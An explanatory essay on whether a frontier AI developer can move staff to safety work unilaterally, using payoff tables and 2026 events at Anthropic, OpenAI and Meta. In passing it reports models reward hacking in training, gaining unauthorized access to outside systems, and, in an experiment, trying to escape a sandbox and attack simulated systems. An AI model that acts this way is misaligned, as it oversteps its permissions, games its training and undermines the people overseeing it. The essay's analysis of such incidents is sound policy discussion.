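# Can One AI Developer Shift Staff to Safety While Its Rivals Keep Building?

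## Safety redeployment and the problem of rivals

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of its staff do capability research to make the models more capable, some build products on top of the models, and some do safety work. Safety work includes alignment research, safeguards, monitoring and security, all aimed at preventing harm from the models. When managers judge that safety work has fallen behind, they can move people into it from capability research and products. But rival companies may move nobody and keep building, while the staff reassigned at the first company do work that mostly doesn't improve its models' capabilities or its products.

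In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

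The July signatories said they had turned to a government because each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The summary in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the stronger claim that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone. The claims differ because a company can resist pressure if it accepts the consequences, and most of the disagreement about redeployment is over how severe those consequences would be.

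### What counts as safety redeployment

Safety redeployment means moving existing staff, usually along with computing power, from capability or product work to safety work. It is unilateral when one developer does it without a matching commitment from rivals, and coordinated when several do it under a shared commitment or rule. Pacing, a broader idea, means developing more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. Redeployment can serve either of the two kinds of pacing that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes: pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between industry and government.

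News reports often lump redeployment together with other measures that require different sacrifices from a developer. A training pause, for example, stops training but may leave staff in the same roles. In the summer of 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks on which a model earns rewards during training) for several weeks. The two measures can overlap, though. In April, the company had frozen changes to these environments for about a month and asked their owners to use the time for testing and repairs, so those people were in effect doing safety work without being transferred.

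A developer that delays a release keeps a finished model from customers while its research continues. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that only delays releases gives up revenue but keeps its lead, meaning the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival in capability.

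Hiring new safety staff costs salaries but doesn't slow development, because it takes nobody off capability research. It can also add less safety across the industry than it seems to, because a developer may hire those staff away from a rival. *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, covers one such hire.

A developer can reassign computing power separately from staff. Moving staff alone may achieve little, because alignment researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. OpenAI once committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the company never kept the commitment.

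### Who moves, and where to

The staff can come from product teams or capability research and move to alignment research, safeguards or security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic defines alignment as ensuring that the models do not themselves cause harm autonomously. It defines safeguards as preventing dangerous use of the models, both through the company's products and inside the company, and security as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the models. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a safeguards organisation that builds deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains user policies.

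Skills transfer better between some of these areas than others. Product engineers already build the kind of systems that security and safeguards depend on, so they can probably be useful there fairly quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 of its product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026. Capability researchers are better suited to alignment research, since both fields involve training large models and running experiments on them, but moving these researchers also slows the next model most. Many other employees' work would hardly change, because keeping servers running or cleaning data is much the same job whatever the model is for.

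The number of people who move therefore means little unless we also know which teams they came from. A developer could move several hundred product engineers without slowing its capability research, but moving thirty of its best training researchers could slow that research within months.

### What "losing ground" can mean

Axios described the danger of slowing alone as "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". The phrase groups losses that need not happen at the same time.

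The most direct risk of moving staff to safety is that the developer loses capability, so its lead shrinks or it falls behind. This risk comes far more from moving capability researchers than from moving product engineers. Moving product engineers threatens revenue, because customers may leave for a rival with newer features. Revenue pays for computing power and researchers, so a commercial loss can become a loss of capability a year or two later. The timing also matters. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a company in that position must convince investors that it will keep growing.

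A developer that shifts staff to safety may also lose researchers who want to work on the strongest models. Others may join because it takes safety seriously, and it is hard to predict which group will be larger.

Finally, influence over the field's rules and norms is at stake. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful building can succeed commercially and so gets developers to compete on safety. A company that falls behind the leading developers makes that case less convincingly. But a company also loses influence if it warns of danger and changes nothing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* illustrates the charge of bad faith with a former Microsoft executive's comment about the July signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop."

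### Two payoff tables

The formal argument about rivals goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams that each give up some safety to finish the first transformative AI before the others. In the model, the chance of disaster can rise with more teams, greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, better information about everyone's capabilities.

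A much simpler model is enough to show what is at issue in redeployment. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to redeploy staff to safety or to race, which means keeping everyone on capability and product work. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first in each cell, and higher is better.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B redeploys | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A redeploys** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
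| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B redeploys, A gets 3 by redeploying and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by redeploying and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had redeployed. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would do better to race even if it were certain that B would redeploy. Avoiding this outcome requires changing the payoffs, through an enforceable agreement, a law or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

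The table assumes that two developers who redeploy do better than two who race. That isn't obvious on commercial grounds alone. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe action earn more than two who always choose the safe one, unless the total includes the accumulated risk of disaster.

The second table is an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

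| | B redeploys | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A redeploys** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B redeploys, A gets 4 by redeploying and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by redeploying. Both redeploying and both racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

In this game, A's better choice depends on the probability, *t*, that it assigns to B redeploying. Redeploying is worth 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 1 + 3*t*, to A, and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*, so redeploying is better when *t* is above one half. A credible promise, an outside inspector or a visible first move by one developer might raise *t* above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these would work unless it also changed the payoffs.

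*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety risks, maps capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Safety redeployment partly fits both, because it takes people out of a capability race and is itself a safe practice. People understandably disagree about which game describes it.

### How a shared catastrophe changes the game

Suppose the first table counts ordinary harms, such as security incidents and lawsuits, but leaves out a catastrophe that would ruin every developer and reduce each one's payoff to zero. Suppose also that the chance of this catastrophe is 40% if at least one developer races and zero if both redeploy. If either developer races, both developers' expected payoffs then fall to 60% of their old values. A developer that races alone gets 2.4 instead of 4, and one that redeploys alone gets 0.6 instead of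 1. If both race, each gets 1.2 instead of 2. If both redeploy, each still gets 3.

The payoffs now have the same order as in the assurance game. A developer whose rival redeploys no longer wants to race, because racing would put its own gains at risk. With these numbers, the change comes when the risk passes 25%, where the lone racer's expected payoff falls from 4 to 3, the same as it would get by redeploying too.

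The danger of a mutual race does not by itself remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, begin with a similar prisoner's dilemma and cut the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1 to allow for catastrophic risk. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. That changes only when they also cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, mainly because the winner of a race may not gain the decisive advantage it hopes for. For the incentive to change, the danger has to extend to a developer that races alone, or the prize for racing alone has to be smaller than it looks.

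Even then, the bad outcome remains possible. If B will race regardless, A faces the 40% risk under either choice and still does better by racing (1.2 versus 0.6). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a more general version of this point: when a catastrophe would harm all players equally, that harm cancels out of the comparison, so the prospect of it need not restrain a race in which the winner takes nearly everything.

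The cancelling depends, however, on the assumption that one developer's choice does not change the risk. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 30% with one racer and 70% with two. Against a racing rival, A now gets 0.7 by redeploying and 0.6 by racing, so it should redeploy even alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two profit-maximising firms. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Safety advances at a fixed rate in their model, so the result applies to slowing down but not to the extra safety that moving staff might produce.

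The danger affects what developers do only if they believe in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about states, whose decisions follow the risk they perceive. Developers may disagree about the danger, so the second table may not apply to all of them. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B, who thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown, has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported.

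Real developers have more options than the tables allow. There are more than two of them, and any one can move fifty people for three months, see what its rivals do and then decide again. The four main views of redeployment differ partly on how much this freedom is worth. Some people think that one developer can redeploy alone, because the decision is its own and it would fall only slightly behind or could catch up. Others think that a developer acting alone falls behind and improves safety little, since less careful rivals then set the pace. Those who want developers to redeploy together think that a shared commitment could improve safety without any developer losing its place in the race. Still others expect that only a shock to all developers or government action will lead to redeployment, and critics of industry self-policing such as Karpf look to regulation.

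## The view that one developer can redeploy alone

A frontier developer doesn't need its rivals' consent to reassign its own staff. People who think one developer can redeploy alone argue that it would lose less by doing so than the prisoner's dilemma implies. Customers pay for safety and reliability, so some of the work recovers its cost. The reassignment can also be short, with people returning to their old jobs once they have met a set standard. The first developer to do it also shows the others that it is possible, and they may follow without an agreement.

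### Safety as part of what customers buy

Mark Zuckerberg made the commercial argument on X on 15 September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he gave two reasons why developers already want to correct their models' behaviour. People won't use agents that work against them or ignore their requests, and a developer whose models cause harm faces significant liability. He expected trust and alignment to become the capabilities that distinguish models, so a developer that neglected alignment would fall behind.

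According to the French technology site Clubic, Zuckerberg also drew a comparison with cars, saying that a carmaker that won't sell a faster car until the car is safe hasn't given up on building better ones. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument at a conference, saying that market pressure would hold companies to account if they released unsafe products.

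In game-theoretic terms, Zuckerberg is disputing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where racing was worth one point more than redeploying whatever the rival did. Suppose customers reward safety work with an extra *b* points for the developer that does it. Against a rival that redeploys, developer A then gets 3 + *b* by redeploying and 4 by racing. Against a rival that races, A gets 1 + *b* by redeploying and 2 by racing. If *b* is more than 1, A should redeploy in both cases, even without a promise from B or a law.

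However, *b* probably shrinks as more people move. The first fifty engineers can fix faults that customers complain about, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. Those who move later work on dangers that no customer has met yet, and few customers will pay extra for that. A developer guided only by its customers would therefore move some staff, but quite possibly far fewer than the danger requires.

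Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. An agent can do what its user asks and still break into somebody else's computer. Liability covers such cases up to a point, but a court can't collect more than a company is worth, so a company has no more financial reason to avoid a global catastrophe than to avoid an accident that merely bankrupts it. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees, because the incentives "do not line up".

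Meta already had these incentives when one of its models hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published an essay on AI risk in August 2026 (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). This one incident doesn't refute Zuckerberg, since an incentive can make accidents rarer without preventing all of them. But a developer can have good commercial reasons to be careful and still not be careful enough.

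To show that one company could act alone, Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse, its new AI model, by several months to focus on safety and security. Meta hadn't first asked its rivals to do the same. "We just did it", he wrote. The delay is decent evidence that a developer will postpone revenue without a matching commitment from its rivals. It is weaker evidence about moving staff to safety, because Zuckerberg didn't say how many people had changed jobs or what Meta had found in the extra months.

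He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He added that other labs could do the same. They could, but serving users brings in money, so a company gives up less by making this commitment than by taking its researchers off their projects.

### Anthropic's reassignment in the spring of 2026

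Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 describes how it moved people to security work. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring couldn't handle, and the company was building new infrastructure quickly.

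Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Researchers also rotated from pretraining (the initial stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their earlier work, and most teams had done so by early summer.

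Exit criteria are a sensible way to keep a reassignment short. A fixed end date might send people back with the work half done, while an open-ended reassignment could take them away from their usual work indefinitely. The company can still loosen its own criteria if the work drags on. Even so, a temporary reassignment is a much smaller commitment than a promise to stop, and in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

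Much of the work was ordinary security engineering. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to run it. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired old configurations and widened its monitoring.

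The month-long freeze on changes to reinforcement-learning environments, also in April, was closer to alignment work. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. Some allowed reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

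During the freeze, environment owners tested and repaired their environments while other staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in production. Some were open to reward hacking, while others had faulty settings or tasks that didn't work. Each had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. A developer that cared only about capability would also have wanted some of this work done, since a model probably learns little of use from a broken task.

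The reassignment and the freeze both came before the incidents of unauthorized access that Anthropic disclosed in July. The August post covered both the spring effort and the response to those incidents, and some reporters conflated the two. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the 150 engineers as one of the company's new measures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, without giving its date. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* correctly placed the reassignment in an earlier push.

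The mistake affects the argument. Anthropic moved its engineers because of its own forecast of where the danger lay. If it had moved them after a public embarrassment, the case would suggest that developers redeploy only when a shock forces them to.

### What the effort cost

A rough estimate from headcount makes the loss of staff time look small. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). The 150 engineers were 6.5% of them, and if they were away for three months, the company gave up about 1.6% of a year's staff time. But the estimate leaves out the researchers who rotated, for whom Anthropic gave no number, and the features that the product teams didn't build. It also treats every employee as equally hard to spare.

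In the same months, Anthropic's revenue run rate, meaning current revenue projected over a full year, grew quickly. It passed $30 billion in April, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025, and was over $47 billion in May. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that it had topped $65 billion by the end of July.

Anthropic also kept releasing new models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos, after withholding all models of that class from the public since April, partly because it judged Mythos too dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches.

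Nobody knows how fast the company would have grown if it hadn't moved 150 engineers, so the fact that its run rate more than doubled between April and July doesn't show that the move cost it little. If the run rate would have reached $70 billion by the end of July with everyone building products, for example, the effort cost $5 billion in annualised revenue.

Other changes in those months could have hidden a loss or exaggerated one. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as its use of agents spread, and that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Such gains from AI tools could hide the loss of a good deal of engineering time. But days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic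 to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, as NDTV reported in *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. That presumably hurt sales for reasons unrelated to staffing.

Revenue is a poor measure of lost capability. Anthropic's spring sales came from models it had already trained, so taking researchers off pretraining in April would show up later, if at all, in the date or strength of a future model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speed-up to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer can speed up that much and still be slower than it would have been if everyone had stayed in their old jobs. To measure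 the difference, an outsider would need the company's training and product schedules from before and after the decision, which Anthropic's post doesn't include.

In an October post on X quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That estimate is for withholding a model, which Anthropic could have done without reassigning any staff. Because the delay and the reassignment overlapped from April, we can't tell from Anthropic's position against its rivals that summer how much the reassignment alone set it back.

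### What the effort covered and missed

The account of the spring effort is Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in looking both careful and successful. Even if the account is accurate, it supports only a limited conclusion. Most of the people Anthropic counted came from product work, so the transfer put revenue at risk more than capability. Much of their work protected the company's systems and secrets, which any company with valuable secrets has reason to do. The commercial case for alignment research is weaker, so a developer's willingness to move staff to security for a spring is only modest evidence that it would do the same for alignment.

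The July incidents also happened despite the effort. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in them, because they took place in an outside company's test environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic acknowledges that the spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. During the environment checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

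Anthropic suspects that these gaps contributed to the incidents, and that worse ones might have occurred if it hadn't invested in checking environments. An experiment gives some support to the second claim. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking, then ran it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off space where a test runs, and attacked simulated outside systems. The company's publicly available models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

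The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about the freeze, because training only on hackable environments is an extreme case, and little more than a tenth of the environments in the production mix had problems. It is still unknown how much of the difference in behaviour came from one month of repairs.

### A second, larger redeployment

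On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. The company also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

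Anthropic did this without a matching commitment from any rival, which is strong evidence that a developer can act alone but poor evidence that it loses little by doing so. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

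Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei described the resulting delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the prospectus it filed in October for its share sale, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors.

Investors showed no obvious alarm. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches argues that the rise is not good evidence that the market rewards caution, because index funds had to buy the stock when MSCI added it to its global indexes at the close that day. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or could see when pretraining began. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company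 had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

In its prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The company therefore probably did delay something, though the disclosure doesn't establish how long it would otherwise have waited.

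### Setting a standard

Such doubts matter for a developer that hopes to lead by example, because rivals have little reason to follow an example they don't believe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the example as spreading mostly through recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

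Thezvi takes that admission further, arguing that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards responsible practice and another towards superintelligence. If even the best practice is inadequate, the benefit of the first race doesn't justify the second. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

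Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Thezvi uses this concession against Anthropic's reasons for racing, but it also supports redeploying alone. If a developer keeps much of its influence in second place, losing a few weeks to safety work hurts it less than people who fear falling behind assume.

The clearest example of a rival following another developer's lead is the commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally, and OpenAI then did the same. According to thezvi, neither has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. The practice is also relatively easy to copy, because a rival can let evaluators in without moving any researchers off capability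 work.

There is less evidence that redeployment spreads in this way. Anthropic published its account of the spring reassignment at the end of August, long after most teams had met their exit criteria, so rivals had no public account to follow while the work was going on. In November, OpenAI appeared to respond within hours of the publication of Amodei's essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

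The essay probably didn't cause OpenAI's decision to hold back a flagship model, since a few hours is hardly long enough to make that decision. OpenAI could have learned of Anthropic's delay from the prospectus a month earlier, or both companies may have been reacting to the same dangers. Moreover, OpenAI matched Anthropic's delay to training, and a developer can delay a training run without moving any staff to safety work.

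## The view that a developer acting alone loses ground

AI executives and researchers increasingly believe that no company can safely slow the AI race on its own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. They argue that leads are so short that a developer can lose first place by delaying a few months, and with it revenue, staff and influence. If the developers that overtake it are less careful, they will build the most dangerous systems, and the delay may not have made anyone safer.

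The conclusion needs all of this to be true, and the evidence is much better for the short leads than for the rest.

### How short the leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that one benchmark usually stops being useful within one to three years, because the best models reach the top of its scale.

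OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and from then until the summer of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median lead at about seven weeks. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November would use up most of a lead that size.

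However, the seven weeks refer to models, and a company's new model can beat its own previous one. In Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than any earlier model in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat it seven weeks later. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.72 in December, but Epoch gives both an uncertainty range of roughly 151 to 161. A developer that holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may also be further ahead than its released models suggest.

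Other rivals are further behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap looks twice as long when measured by one company's progress. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

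A six-week delay uses up about a third of the average lead over open-weight models and a fifth of the average lead over Chinese ones. A developer that loses first place because of such a delay will most likely lose it to another American company.

### What an index lead is worth

A developer can lead commercially without having the highest-scoring model. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic commercially ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had focused early on enterprise customers. Its Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, was about three points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index. Axios also warned that Anthropic's commercial lead might not last, since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

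The index measures performance on tests and leaves out price, reliability, sales staff and the work a customer would have to redo to switch suppliers. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over its competitors has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. In such a market, a developer in second place can still sell a great deal, but customers who see little difference between models may also find it easier to leave.

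Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of how much having weaker models hurts a developer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He thinks that people disliked several of its Opus models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% over three months to $16.8 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that Hindustan Times reports for the whole first half of the year in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Falling behind for a quarter seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth without stopping it, though falling behind for a year could be much worse.

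Losing ground could matter more once AI systems do most AI research. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, "closing the loop" in this way is the core of the business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If a rival's models start speeding up its research several weeks before Anthropic's do, the rival could use those weeks to pull further ahead. This is a stronger reason to fear a short delay than the 2026 sales figures are.

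The possibility that AI will develop its own successors is also a reason to do the safety work before then. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that models could also pass on flaws to their successors that would be hard to detect or fix. A developer could reach that stage before its rivals and find that it can't trust the models doing its research.

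### When the sacrifice doesn't reduce risk

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* uses the episode to show that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

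OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics note that its agreement allows a wide range of military uses. Anthropic lost government business, but its app rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts within days.

Refusing a customer differs from moving staff to safety work, though, because a rival can replace the refused service almost at once. Safety work still makes the developer's own models safer, but whether it lowers the total risk depends on how much ground the developer loses and how careless its rivals are.

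Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if developer A builds the first truly dangerous system and 30% if developer B does, and A has a 60% chance of being first. The total risk is then 24%. If A redeploys staff to safety, the chance of disaster if it is first falls to 15%, but it also becomes less likely to be first. If A's chance of being first falls to 50%, the total risk drops to 22.5%, and the redeployment is worthwhile. If A's chance falls to 20%, the total risk rises to 27%. With these invented numbers, the redeployment leaves the total risk unchanged if A's chance of being first falls to 40%.

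More generally, let *a* be A's chance of being first before the redeployment and *a′* its chance afterwards. Let *s* be the reduction in A's own risk, and *g* the amount by which B's risk exceeds A's original risk. Redeployment lowers the total risk if *a′s* is greater than (*a* − *a′*)*g*. If B is as careful as A was originally, *g* is zero, and A's lower chance of being first adds no risk. Short leads alone don't show that redeployment backfires. A has to show that its chance of being first would fall a lot, that B is much less careful, or some of both.

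The calculation holds B's risk fixed. The total risk falls further if B adopts methods that A publishes, but it may rise if B responds by speeding up its own development.

A rival's accident can also hurt a careful developer. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company's own safety work therefore only partly protects it from these consequences.

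### What the July letter claims

People often cite the letter "Pacing the Frontier" as evidence that no company can slow down alone, because its signers are in a good position to know about competitive pressure. The full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, makes a more limited claim.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They say industry, government and society may need the option to buy time. They aren't asking anyone to slow down now, but they want an international effort, with US support, to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

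The letter describes the pressure against slowing alone as affecting countries as well as companies. It doesn't estimate what a company would lose by slowing, and it doesn't discuss moving staff to safety. It is good evidence that many insiders feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how much ground a developer would lose by moving a hundred researchers.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the signatory list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's employees supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter. Mowshowitz passes on a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, with SpaceX conspicuously missing.

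The signatories include people who can reassign staff themselves. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, Axios reports. An executive who cites competitive pressure is partly describing his or her own choice.

Some signatories' comments show the difference between being unable and unwilling to act alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Vie McCoy thought the letter asked the government for something developers couldn't do on their own, but also wrote that recent events had shown a need to dedicate more resources to alignment. OpenAI could dedicate those resources without the government's help.

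### Two commitments that weakened

OpenAI made its 20% pledge to the Superalignment team in July 2023 and planned to spend the computing power over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint supports the report that OpenAI never kept the pledge, though it doesn't show what share the team received.

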